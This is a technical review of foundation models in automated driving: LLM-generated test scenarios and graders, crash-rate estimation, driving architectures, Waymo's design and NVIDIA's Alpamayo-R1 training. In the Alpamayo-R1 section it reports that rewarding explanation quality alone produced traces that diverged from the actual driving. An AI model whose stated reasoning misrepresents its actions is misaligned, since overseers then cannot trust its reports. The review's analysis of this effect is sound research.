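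Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, tried to separate avoidable collisions from the rest. Their program looks at the last two seconds before impact. It labels the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

d_stop = v² / (2a) + 1.5

where v is the car's speed in m/s, a is an assumed braking rate of 6.5 m/s², and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. They compared their own generator, which uses two LLMs, with ChatScene and with PAFOT, a genetic search that uses no LLM. All three created highway scenes in CARLA with two other cars, and CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the ego vehicle at a target speed of either 60 or 48 mph.

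| Method | Collisions at 60 mph | Avoidable share of these | Collisions at 48 mph | Avoidable share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 39.8% | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| PAFOT | 77.7% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 30.8% |
| ChatScene | 52.4% | 23.6% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

At 60 mph, 100 Teach-to-Crash scenarios produced about 91 collisions, of which only about 37 counted as avoidable under this test. The other methods produced fewer avoidable collisions, though the avoidable share varied widely between runs.

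Part of the rise from 40% to 80% between the two speeds may come from the two-second window. At 60 mph, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 57 metres, but the car covers only 54 metres in two seconds. A crash into a stationary obstacle would therefore count as unavoidable, even if the obstacle had been visible for half a minute. At 48 mph, the car needs 37 metres to stop and covers 43, so the same crash would count as avoidable.

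The test also doesn't account for the information available to the car. Two seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, the road ahead was still empty, so that crash would count as avoidable if the formula were taken literally. Ghazal and colleagues chose the limits themselves and reasonably call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. The "time-to-collision" they report, which averages 18.3 seconds, is the time from the start of the run to the impact, not the quantity defined above.

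### From Words to Collisions

These measures are easy to calculate, but somebody has to interpret them for thousands of scenarios. In *From Words to Collisions*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could interpret them and whether it could then turn a safe scenario into a dangerous one. They ran 6,000 recorded scenarios in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator, with a conventional planner controlling the ego vehicle. The planner reached its goal without a collision in more than 4,700 scenarios and collided in about 1,000.

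The researchers compared two text formats for describing a scene to an LLM. The Cartesian format lists the position, velocity, orientation and acceleration of every vehicle in the map's coordinates. The ego-centric format gives each vehicle's position and motion relative to the ego vehicle (EV), along and across its path, and adds sentences such as "The obstacle is approaching the EV longitudinally from the front". Both formats include the lanes but leave out traffic signs.

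The prompt gives the LLM the role of a collision expert. It defines time to collision (TTC) and minimum distance to collision, and sets thresholds for converting their values into a risk score from 0 (collision) to 5 (very low risk). It also includes solved examples and three steps for the LLM to follow: examine the trajectories, identify the critical vehicles, and then judge the scene.

The LLM had two grading tasks. In one, it received a complete scenario and had to report whether the ego vehicle collided. In the other, it received one second of history for vehicles within 30 metres and had to predict whether the situation would soon become dangerous. Each task used 100 positive and 100 negative cases. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

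| Format | Collisions found | False collision alarms | Dangerous situations predicted | False danger alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | 12 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Ego-centric | 96 | 20 | 84 | 18 |

The text format mattered far more than the choice of LLM. With ego-centric text, GPT-4o found 95 collisions and raised 20 false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3 found 97 and raised 19. With Cartesian text, GPT-4o found only one collision and DeepSeek-V3 two. The prompt also changed the balance between missed collisions and false alarms. Given ego-centric text and a prompt without definitions, steps or examples, Gemini found 54 collisions and raised no false alarms. Adding each of these elements helped it find more collisions, but the full prompt produced the most false alarms.

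These are good detection rates, but the test used an artificially even mix of 100 collisions and 100 safe runs. If the same error rates held across the original dataset, the LLM would correctly flag about 960 of the 1,000 collisions and wrongly flag about 940 of the 4,700 safe runs, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. The simulator already records collisions exactly, and Gao and colleagues took the correct answers for both tasks from ordinary software. An LLM would be more useful for judgements that have no formula, but this experiment did not test any. The three LLMs are now old, and newer ones may handle raw coordinates better.

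To create a dangerous scenario, the system starts from a safe one and gives the LLM the time to collision (TTC) and minimum distance for each vehicle. The LLM scores the vehicles and picks an attacker within 30 metres of the ego vehicle, either in front of it or to its side. In response to a second prompt, the LLM rewrites the attacker's trajectory, as positions and velocities, to make a collision more likely. It writes several versions and scores each with the risk prompt, and the system keeps the one with the lowest score. In a scene from Antwerp, the attacker's score fell over time until the attacker hit the ego vehicle. The paper presents only this case and gives no success rate. It also does not establish whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the attacker.

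### Models as judges of realism and driving

Judging realism suits an LLM better, because no simple formula covers it. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took scenarios from DeepScenario, a dataset generated under realism constraints, and made small changes to the numbers, such as increasing a position value by 1%. It then had three LLMs repeatedly judge text descriptions of the scenarios. GPT-5 judged 61% realistic, Mistral Small 3.2 74% and Llama 4 Maverick 80%.

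Wu and colleagues assume that all the scenarios are realistic, so they treat these percentages as success rates. No human checked this assumption for the study, so GPT-5 may have misjudged the other 39% or noticed real defects in them. The test also contains no deliberately unrealistic scenarios, so a grader that approved everything would score 100%. GPT-5's instability is more worrying. On a robustness scale from −5 to 20, it scored 16.9 on one road and only 7.2 on another.

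*LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which edits driving scenes from text instructions, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its results. All three ranked it above two competitors, but their estimates of its collision rate ranged from 0.16% to 1.98%. Model graders therefore seem usable for comparing generators when the differences are large, but not for estimating how often something goes wrong.

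There is more evidence on whether models agree with people about the quality of driving than about the quality of scenarios. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a VLM to choose between two trajectories as people would. In its test set, people preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of 1,166 pairs, so a program that always chose the human's would agree with them 78% of the time. Agreement on this set should be compared with that 78%, not with the 50% expected from guessing. *DriveJudge* (2026) measures agreement on 862 pairs from related data, for which GPT-4 supplied the preferences and people verified them. The set excludes ambiguous pairs, which probably makes agreement look higher than it would be in difficult cases.

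In *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), three people graded 100 answers to "what if" questions about traffic without seeing the scores from the LLM GLM-4.7. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and concluded that GLM-4.7 reliably approximates expert judgement, although it may still have biases. This supports using the model to grade many answers, but judging a written answer is easier than judging a simulated traffic scene.

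### What human reviewers check

Human reviewers answer different questions in different studies, so a high score has to be read alongside the question they were asked. *TrafficAlign* (2026) had six graduate students rate how likely 100 scenarios were to occur in a named place. The mean ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for New York City and 4.63 for Yellowstone. A scenario can score well on this question without testing anything difficult. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) recruited 30 experienced drivers to judge how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved in 12 videos. Anyone who gave a rating below neutral had to explain it, which is useful because the explanation can point to the fault.

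In *Text2Scenario* (2025), reviewers scored 23 of 368 scenarios on how well they matched the text and whether the driving made sense. The scores averaged 0.97 for the match and 0.95 for the driving. The reviewers' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for the match but 0.76 for the driving. The lower agreement on driving is unsurprising, because people can check a lorry's position against a sentence but have to judge from experience whether a lane change was sensible. In *Txt2Sce* (2025), the system's own developers checked the output. They each worked independently, which reduces careless errors, but they were still judging their own system.

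People also make mistakes about driving scenes. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), human accuracy peaked at 65% with animations and at 56% with similar material shown as a collage of frames. Reviewers should therefore watch scenarios as animations, preferably with speeds and distances shown. Human ratings are still the best available reference for realism, but a model's rating isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from one reviewer's.

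*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with testing experts at nine companies, one from each. None described an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is realistic or complete enough. One warned that AI-generated critical scenarios can become unrepresentative of actual driving, and another found realism especially hard to judge in camera images and lidar data.

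### Do language models repeat familiar hazards?

An LLM tends to produce likely continuations of its prompt, so requests for a dangerous situation may well repeatedly produce a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. If so, a thousand generated tests could contain only a few distinct scenarios. The evidence on how varied the tests are is mixed, partly because researchers measure variety in different ways.

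On one measure, LLMs generate more varied scenarios than PAFOT, an older method that uses genetic search. Ghazal and colleagues gave each scenario a fingerprint that records the positions of the two other cars at six points in time and their speeds in steps of 10 mph. They then calculated how much the fingerprints differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. At 60 mph, the two LLM methods, Teach-to-Crash and ChatScene, averaged 0.54 and 0.52, compared with 0.34 for PAFOT. Only Teach-to-Crash also produced more distinct fingerprints among the collisions in each run, with 405 compared with 236 for PAFOT and 199 for ChatScene.

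The study's figures suggest that ChatScene's count was low simply because it caused few collisions, only about 202 per run, and nearly every one had its own fingerprint. The study instead suggests that ChatScene's varied wording often compiles into similar behaviour. Nearly all of Teach-to-Crash's collisions, about 409 per run, also had their own fingerprints. A measure that counts almost every crash as new cannot distinguish a new kind of hazard from a cut-in that happens 10 mph faster. Every scene also involved two cars on a highway, so the experiment could not show whether an LLM would generate hazards such as a fallen ladder or a loose horse.

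Some evidence on whether LLMs can find new hazards comes from safety analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong before they write any tests. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Qualcomm study of automatic emergency braking in which LLMs helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual methods. An LLM can evidently add to an engineer's list, but nobody knows how many hazards were still missing after the additions.

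Diversity is how much scenarios differ from one another, while *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how much of the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain (ODD) a dataset includes. For example, a thousand very different cut-ins are diverse but don't cover pedestrians. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that the field has no unified definition of coverage. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists measures as different as the number of failure types, the overlap with real-world data and the share of a driving network's neurons that the tests activate. A high score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

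A sensible precaution is to divide the ODD into categories, such as road type, road user, manoeuvre and weather, and to generate scenarios for each combination instead of repeatedly asking for "something dangerous". This prevents the LLM from filling the test set with the hazards it generates most often, though somebody still has to think of the categories. One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues suggested combining AI generation with large amounts of road data, which could supply categories that the engineers had missed and the LLM had not produced.

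### Why many dangerous scenarios do not give a crash rate

Even a realistic and varied test set does not show how often a car will fail on the road. That depends on how often the car meets each situation as well as how often it fails there:

failures per mile = Σ (exposure per mile × failure probability)

To estimate a driving system's failures per mile, multiply how often each situation occurs per mile by the system's failure rate in it, then add the results for all situations, counting none twice. If a system fails in 2% of encounters with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry, and meets this situation once per 10,000 miles, the situation contributes 0.02 × 1/10,000, or 2 failures per million miles. An ordinary lane change, made once per mile with one failure per million attempts, would add another failure per million miles.

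An error in the exposure estimate changes the estimated failure rate by the same factor. The result is 20 failures per million miles if the car meets the pedestrian situation once per 1,000 miles, but 0.2 if it meets it once per 100,000 miles. More simulation reduces the uncertainty in the failure probability, but not in the exposure. Twenty failures in 1,000 representative runs put the failure probability between roughly 1.3% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence, and 100,000 runs would narrow that range considerably.

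The estimated frequency of a rare situation could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten. If a fleet met the situation three times in 30,000 miles, the best estimate would be once per 10,000 miles. Assuming independent encounters at a constant rate, the 95% range runs from about once per 3,400 miles to once per 48,000. If the probability of failure in each encounter were exactly 2%, the expected failure rate would be between 0.4 and 5.8 per million miles.

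The failure probability can also mislead, because it has to reflect the encounters that occur in real traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes searches that deliberately steer towards conditions in which the driving system fails. Teach-to-Crash produced collisions in 91% of its scenarios at 60 mph because its LLMs were used to search for them. Multiplying that figure by an exposure of once per 10,000 miles would give a meaningless prediction of 91 crashes per million miles. Importance sampling can correct for the search if the tester knows how likely each scenario is in real traffic and how likely the generator was to choose it. An LLM that writes a scenario from a prompt provides neither probability in a usable form, so its scenarios can help engineers find faults, but the frequencies have to come from records of actual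 driving.

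## Four ways a foundation model enters the driving decision

When a foundation model helps drive a car, the harm its mistakes can cause depends on which decisions it makes and which of them other software can still change. Developers use four basic arrangements, and some cars combine them.

| Arrangement | Input to the foundation model | Output | Update rate | Authority over the car | Typical failure |
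|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM picks a manoeuvre | Text description of the scene | One item from a short list, such as "slow down" | One choice per answer, which can take seconds | Chooses the manoeuvre, which ordinary software carries out | The description omits what matters, or the choice comes too late |
| A slow VLM advises a fast planner | Camera images and the car's state | A suggested trajectory, settings or limits | VLM: every half second to five seconds; planner or controller: 10 to 20 times a second | The planner decides, using the advice | The planner acts on mistaken or outdated advice |
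| One VLA drives | Camera images, route instruction, recent movement | A trajectory | As fast as the VLA itself can run | Sets the trajectory, unless a separate check rejects it | A plausible trajectory that misjudges positions or distances |
| A large model teaches a small one | Recorded and simulated driving | Examples for the small model to copy | None in the car | None in the car, where the small model drives | The small model copies errors or misses rare cases |

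The worker with the stop paddle, whom a conventional perception module might report only as a stationary pedestrian, shows the differences well.

### A language model picks a manoeuvre

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested the earliest of these arrangements on a simulated motorway. At each step, a program wrote out the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and nearby vehicles. GPT-3.5 reasoned about this text and chose one of five actions: accelerate, hold speed, slow down, or change lane to the left or right.

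A successful run lasted 30 simulated seconds without a collision, with the LLM making one decision per second. Without examples in the prompt, the median run lasted less than five seconds, so DiLu keeps a memory of past scenes and the reasoning that led to a good decision in each. For a new scene, the program retrieves the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt. After a crash, GPT-4 identifies the wrong decision and writes a corrected version for the memory.

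With 40 stored scenes, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, about the same as a reinforcement learning system after 600,000 training episodes. In denser traffic with an extra lane, DiLu succeeded in 35% of runs, while the other system lost most of its performance. The comparison is rough because each setting had only ten test scenarios, and these crash rates would be unacceptable in a road vehicle. Still, the experiment suggests that an LLM can need far fewer driving examples than a network trained from scratch.

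Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds of real time, so the simulator must have paused for the LLM. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucinations remained. Another problem is that the LLM receives only what the description contains. DiLu's descriptions covered movement, so the worker with the stop paddle would have appeared only as a stationary object at certain coordinates, and the LLM could not have applied whatever it may have learned about stop paddles.

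*RAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text description with images. Its VLM receives a camera view, a generated view from above, the most similar scene from a database and the manoeuvre the recorded car made in that scene. It picks a manoeuvre from a longer list that includes stopping, reversing and turning round. Because existing VLMs judged space poorly, Wang and colleagues first trained theirs on more than 100,000 questions about the type, size and distance of objects. The retrieved scene can still mislead the VLM. For example, a street with a worker holding a paddle may look most like the same street on an ordinary day, when the recorded car drove straight on.

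### A slow model advises a fast planner

A VLM that needs seconds to answer can still be useful if another program drives the car in the meantime. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. The VLM describes the road and weather, picks out the few objects that matter, and plans in increasing detail. It first lists a sequence of manoeuvres, then states what the car should do, in response to what and for how long, and finally writes a trajectory.

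DriveVLM-Dual, the hybrid version, uses a conventional 3D detector to help the VLM locate objects. Software compares the objects the VLM marked in the image with those the detector found. When an object matches, the software adds the detector's coordinates and movement history to the VLM's prompt. If there is no match, as with an unusual animal the detector has no category for, the VLM relies on the image alone. The fast planner can then start from the VLM's trajectory and refine it with newer data. In the road closure example, the VLM could suggest stopping before the worker, and the planner would adjust the stop for traffic that had moved since.

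On nuScenes, the VLM alone did worse than VAD, a fast end-to-end planner, but the two together did better than either:

| System | Mean displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD alone | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| DriveVLM alone | 0.40 m | 0.27% |
| DriveVLM-Dual with VAD | 0.31 m | 0.10% |

These results are open-loop and have the weaknesses of such tests. Tian and colleagues also ran the hybrid on a production vehicle with two Orin-X processors, one for the fast driving system and one for the VLM. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average.

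Advice can also take the form of settings. Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-MPC*, combine a VLM with model predictive control. About every 0.1 seconds, the controller calculates how the car would move under different accelerations, picks the sequence with the lowest cost and applies the first step. In simplified form, the cost is

J = Σ [Q(v − v_d)² + Ru² + Q_h(g − g_d)²]

where v is the car's speed, v_d the desired speed, u the commanded acceleration, g the gap to the vehicle ahead or stop line, and g_d the desired gap. Q, R and Q_h set how much each term counts. About every five seconds, the VLM updates the desired speed, the time gap, two of the weights and how many steps the controller looks ahead. At a rainy junction in Boston, it lowered the desired speed from 6.5 to 2.0 m/s as the car approached. Long and colleagues note that the car could not have stopped safely and smoothly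 before the line with the higher setting, which shows the danger of outdated advice.

VLM-MPC compared its system with an LLM that planned the movement directly, using scenes from nuScenes. The direct planner headed towards parked cars beside a work zone and, in another scene, accelerated towards a vehicle stopped at a junction. It also called for braking at 23.2 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do. The shortest time VLM-MPC left between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it was 1.03 seconds, but the same controller with fixed settings and no VLM left at least 1.10 seconds. The VLM widened the smallest gap in six of eight groups of conditions and narrowed it in the other two, so much of the safety seems to come from the controller. The test covered only speed control and assumed perfect detection of other vehicles.

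*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to set the limits within which the controller may act. Every two seconds, the VLM labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. Fixed software converts the labels into estimates of tyre grip and visibility, which determine how hard the car may brake or steer and how much distance it must keep. The controller chooses its actions within those limits 20 times a second. In CARLA, this system completed every trial and did better than both a conventional controller and another VLM-based one.

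This is a promising use of a VLM, because it can choose between "wet" and "snow" more easily than it can estimate a safe distance. But the formal safety guarantee depends on correct labels. The only surface labels are dry, wet and snow, so a road with black ice would get the wrong label.

### One model produces the trajectory

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model for the whole planning task. The model, built by Waymo for research, receives video from cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as text. It outputs future positions, also as text, which other software converts into steering and acceleration. Training for this basic task needs no human labels, because the recording already shows where the car went next.

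EMMA writes coordinates as ordinary numbers, which takes more tokens than having a special token for each location. Hwang and colleagues chose this format so that EMMA could draw on what the underlying language model, Gemini, learned in its original training. With other prompts, EMMA locates objects in 3D, maps the lanes or decides whether something temporarily blocks the road. Training on planning, object detection and lane mapping together improved all three.

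EMMA can also write a rationale covering the scene, the important objects and their coordinates, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision. For the road closure, it might locate the worker, describe the raised paddle and decide to stop. Hwang and colleagues found that putting the trajectory before or after the rationale made little difference to quality, so in an urgent situation the model could write the trajectory first and skip the rationale.

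Newer VLAs produce trajectories differently. AutoVLA generates tokens that represent physically feasible pieces of a trajectory, so it doesn't have to spell out coordinates digit by digit. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) computes all future positions in parallel, using trained queries that extract the relevant information from the VLM. *AutoMoT* runs reasoning and action at different rates, which gives it some of the advantages of a slow adviser without a separate planner. Its tests suggest that a general VLM can understand many driving scenes from a prompt alone but still needs training on driving data to produce good actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also belong to this group.

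A single model loses nothing it detected about the paddle in a handoff to a separate planner, but it also has no separate planner to correct its distance estimates. EMMA cannot use lidar or radar, which would help with distance. Hwang and colleagues also list its heavy computing needs and the resources required for realistic closed-loop tests as obstacles to deployment.

### A large model teaches a smaller one

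Distillation uses a large model to train a small one that drives the car, so the large model doesn't have to run in the car. Developers first train the large teacher model, run it on many driving scenes, and train the small student model to reproduce its outputs.

The teacher's output can contain more information than a recording. At the road closure, a human driver's recording contains only what that driver did, for instance stopping. The teacher might give a probability of 70% to stopping, 25% to creeping forward and 5% to driving on. A common training loss measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's, p_T:

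L = Σₖ p_T(k) log [p_T(k) / p_S(k)]

The sum runs over the possible actions k, and the loss is zero when the two models agree completely. The student therefore learns that creeping forward is a reasonable second choice and driving on is not. The teacher can also label simulated scenes in which no human drove.

A student can match its teacher closely on average and still fail in rare but important scenes. If people directing traffic appear in one in 10,000 training samples, a student can disagree with its teacher on every one of those samples and still agree with it 99.99% of the time. Developers therefore need to include enough rare scenes in the training data and test the student on them separately. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the teacher's output whether or not that output is correct.

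### Waymo's combination

Waymo combines a VLM that supplies hints, a jointly trained driving model and distillation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three main components of the Waymo Foundation Model. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports quick reactions. The driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Gemini and its own driving data, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed into the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and produces maps, trajectories for the car and signals for checking those trajectories.

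Waymo illustrates the VLM's role with a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past. The VLM can signal that the situation is dangerous, prompting the car to take another route or turn round. It influences driving only through such signals, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls "hints". The post says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Neither post gives the VLM's update rate or the share of its hints that are correct.

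Waymo presents its design as an alternative to a pure end-to-end system. The components exchange learned numerical features, so training can adjust the whole system together. They also produce structured information, such as objects and lane layouts, that software can check. A separate validation layer in the car tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. According to Waymo, this layer is partly AI-based.

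Waymo builds three systems from the same foundation model: the Driver, which drives; the Simulator, which creates situations for training and testing; and the Critic, which grades the driving. For each, Waymo adapts the model into a large teacher and distils it into a smaller student. The Driver's student must run in the car, while the other two must process enormous amounts of simulation and driving data at a reasonable cost. The Critic flags poor driving in road data, and engineers' systems generate better alternatives to train on. The Simulator and Critic then test the result before Waymo decides, through its safety process, whether to release it.

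The Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model, so its improvements and blind spots can affect all three. If the model cannot interpret stop paddles, the Driver may ignore one, the Simulator may never generate one, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A Critic derived from the same model only partly reduces this risk, so the human judgement and other evaluation methods that Waymo also uses matter more.

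### What is in public use in late 2026

Waymo offers a driverless service and reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. That total covers all the software versions it has used, not just the current architecture.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has put its second-generation VLA into customers' cars as supervised driver assistance. The Chinese technology site ifanr covered the company's November event in *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026). XPeng claims that assisted driving made up more than half of the distance driven in the first month after release, but this figure measures use, not safety. Owners of older cars with two Orin-X chips are due to start receiving a distilled version in December, and results for the full model may not apply to that version.

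XPeng has reportedly removed the step in which its second-generation VLA describes the scene in words before acting. ifanr does not mention this change, so it is unconfirmed here. If the report is right, the model is closer to an ordinary end-to-end network than its name suggests, and engineers would have no reasoning trace to inspect.

XPeng's driverless work is at a much earlier stage. The company has begun carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee may be elsewhere in the car. It plans to start a demonstration service in some areas by the end of 2026, which would not yet be a regular commercial service.

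Li Auto ran DriveVLM-Dual on a production vehicle in 2024, which shows that the hybrid could run on a car's computers, but not what the company's customers use now. DeepRoute.ai, a supplier of driver assistance, presented a 40-billion-parameter VLA in March 2026 and says that it can drive, explain events and grade trajectories. The company also says it had delivered driving systems in more than 250,000 cars by the end of 2025. That total predates the presentation and covers its systems in general, so it does not show how many cars run the new model, or whether any car runs the full model.

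Waymo and XPeng disagree about whether supervised driving is a good route to driverless service. Waymo calls improving a driver assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", because a supervising human can deal with situations that the system would otherwise have to handle. XPeng is developing its robotaxi from the same technical base as its customers' cars, and ifanr argues that this could let it undercut companies that use more expensive sensors. Waymo has a commercial interest in its argument, but it also has extensive experience with driverless cars, which XPeng does not yet have.

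## How a reasoning driving model is built and what the reasoning adds

XPeng has reportedly removed the written reasoning step from its driving model, while NVIDIA has built a family of models around one. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the NVIDIA models in unusual detail, from the camera input to the training rewards, and compares it with versions that do not reason. The model is a VLA that writes a short reasoning trace before producing a trajectory, for instance that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.

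### From camera images to 64 waypoints

The model processes a single sequence of camera images, past motion, reasoning trace and trajectory, in that order, and each part depends on everything before it. In NVIDIA's experiments, the images came from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the input covered the last two seconds. A vision encoder divides each image into small patches and condenses them into tokens, so that an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The car's recent movement and any route instruction also become tokens.

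All of these tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video of the physical world. It writes the reasoning trace one token at a time. At the road closure, a good trace might read "Stop for the worker holding up a stop paddle in the lane ahead".

A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the trajectory from the VLM's internal representations of the images, the past motion and the trace, rather than from the trace's text. The trace can therefore influence the trajectory, but the action expert could also rely on the images and past motion alone.

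The action expert uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, a program mixes the recorded driving commands u with random noise ε:

uₛ = s·u + (1 − s)·ε

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded commands). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, u − ε. In the car, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. If the right acceleration at some moment is −2 m/s² and the noise is +1, the direction is −3, and ten steps of one tenth each lead from +1 to −2. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, so the model can propose both stopping before the worker and creeping past.

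The result is 64 waypoints at 10 Hz, each with a position and a heading. They cover 6.4 seconds, which NVIDIA usually rounds to six. The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a powerful NVIDIA processor.

### Why the decoder predicts acceleration and curvature

The action expert does not predict the waypoints directly. For each tenth of a second, it predicts an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. Ordinary equations of motion then give the next speed and heading:

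v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·(v·Δt + ½a·Δt²)

The bracket in the second equation is the distance driven during the step. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² on a curve with a radius of 50 metres, so κ is 0.02. After 0.1 seconds, its speed is 9.8 m/s, and it has driven 0.99 metres and turned by about 1.1 degrees. The next step starts from these values, so the car cannot jump sideways or turn on the spot.

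NVIDIA first tried training on positions and found that sensor noise made learning less stable. If one waypoint in an otherwise steady drive is just 5 centimetres too far forward, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² at that point to follow the path exactly. NVIDIA therefore calculates smoothed accelerations and curvatures from each recorded path and uses those as training targets.

NVIDIA compared this decoder with a model of the same size that generated the trajectory as six discrete tokens. The decoder increased the share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. In simulation, it increased the average distance between close encounters that were the car's fault from 0.59 ± 0.17 km to 1.27 ± 0.34 km. The two models differed in both representation and decoding method, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

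The VLM also outputs trajectories as discrete tokens, two for each waypoint, but only during training. Reasoning and movement then share one vocabulary, so reinforcement learning can adjust them together. In the car, the action expert produces the trajectory instead, because generating the 128 tokens one after another would be much slower.

### Labels that connect a decision to its cause

The model needs examples to learn to reason about driving. NVIDIA found three faults in existing datasets. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited things irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather, and some referred to events that had not yet happened. NVIDIA uses a stricter procedure for its own labels, called Chain of Causation.

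A labeller starts with a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. In the two seconds of video before that moment, the labeller marks whatever could affect the decision, such as the worker and the paddle. The labelling tool shows the next six seconds only after this step. The labeller then picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, which includes yielding, changing lane and moving over slightly within the lane, and writes a sentence that explains the decision using only causes marked in the earlier video. A second person checks each label, and experienced auditors also check 10% to 20% of them.

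People made or verified only about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, software finds the moments when the car's movement changes, and a large VLM such as GPT-5 labels them by following much the same steps as people do. The full dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision and its causes. Its answers matched human evaluations 92% of the time. That is reassuring, but the models that write and evaluate the labels could share blind spots, which is also a risk with Waymo's Critic.

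A more basic limit is that labellers explain each decision after the fact. They see that the driver slowed down and look for a cause in the video. If the driver slowed down because a passenger asked a question, the labeller will either wrongly attribute it to something in the street or have to discard the clip. The labels are useful for training because they give plausible reasons for good driving, but they do not record what the driver was thinking.

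### Supervised training and three rewards

NVIDIA first trains the model on its general driving data to produce trajectories. In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce the labelled reasoning and the recorded trajectory together. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained this way can memorise common phrases, mention objects that are not in the scene, or produce a trajectory that contradicts its reasoning. In one example, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never moved off again.

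Reinforcement learning is meant to fix these faults. For each scene, the model generates a group of answers, each with a trace and a trajectory, and a program compares every answer's reward with the group average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training gives most weight to the answers whose rewards are furthest above the average. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version. Because this stage takes a lot of compute, NVIDIA concentrates on scenes where the model's likely answers are not the ones that earn high rewards, and mixes in a similar number of random scenes.

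The reward has three parts:

- For reasoning quality, another large model compares the trace with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- For agreement between reasoning and action, software converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". The reward is 1 if these match the behaviour described in the trace, in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- For trajectory quality, software penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky movement.

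NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time to a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Displacement error here is measured on the model's most likely answer.

| Training | Displacement error | Reasoning grade | Agreement of reasoning and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
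| + all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding good explanations alone produced much better explanations, but they matched the driving less often than before. A developer who looked only at the traces would have thought that the model had improved in every respect.

The agreement reward fixed most of this, but the gains in the grade and the agreement score are less impressive than they look because the training rewarded exactly those quantities. Close encounters fell most when NVIDIA added the safety reward, which acts on the trajectory and doesn't involve language. Agreement also doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the action, since the trace and the trajectory could both follow from the same image of a red light.

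### How close the trajectories come to the recorded ones

NVIDIA's main open-loop measure is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. The model generates K trajectories for the same scene. For each one, a program calculates the average displacement error over all T waypoints, and only the lowest value counts:

minADE_K = min over k of (1/T) Σᵢ ‖p̂ₖᵢ − pᵢ‖

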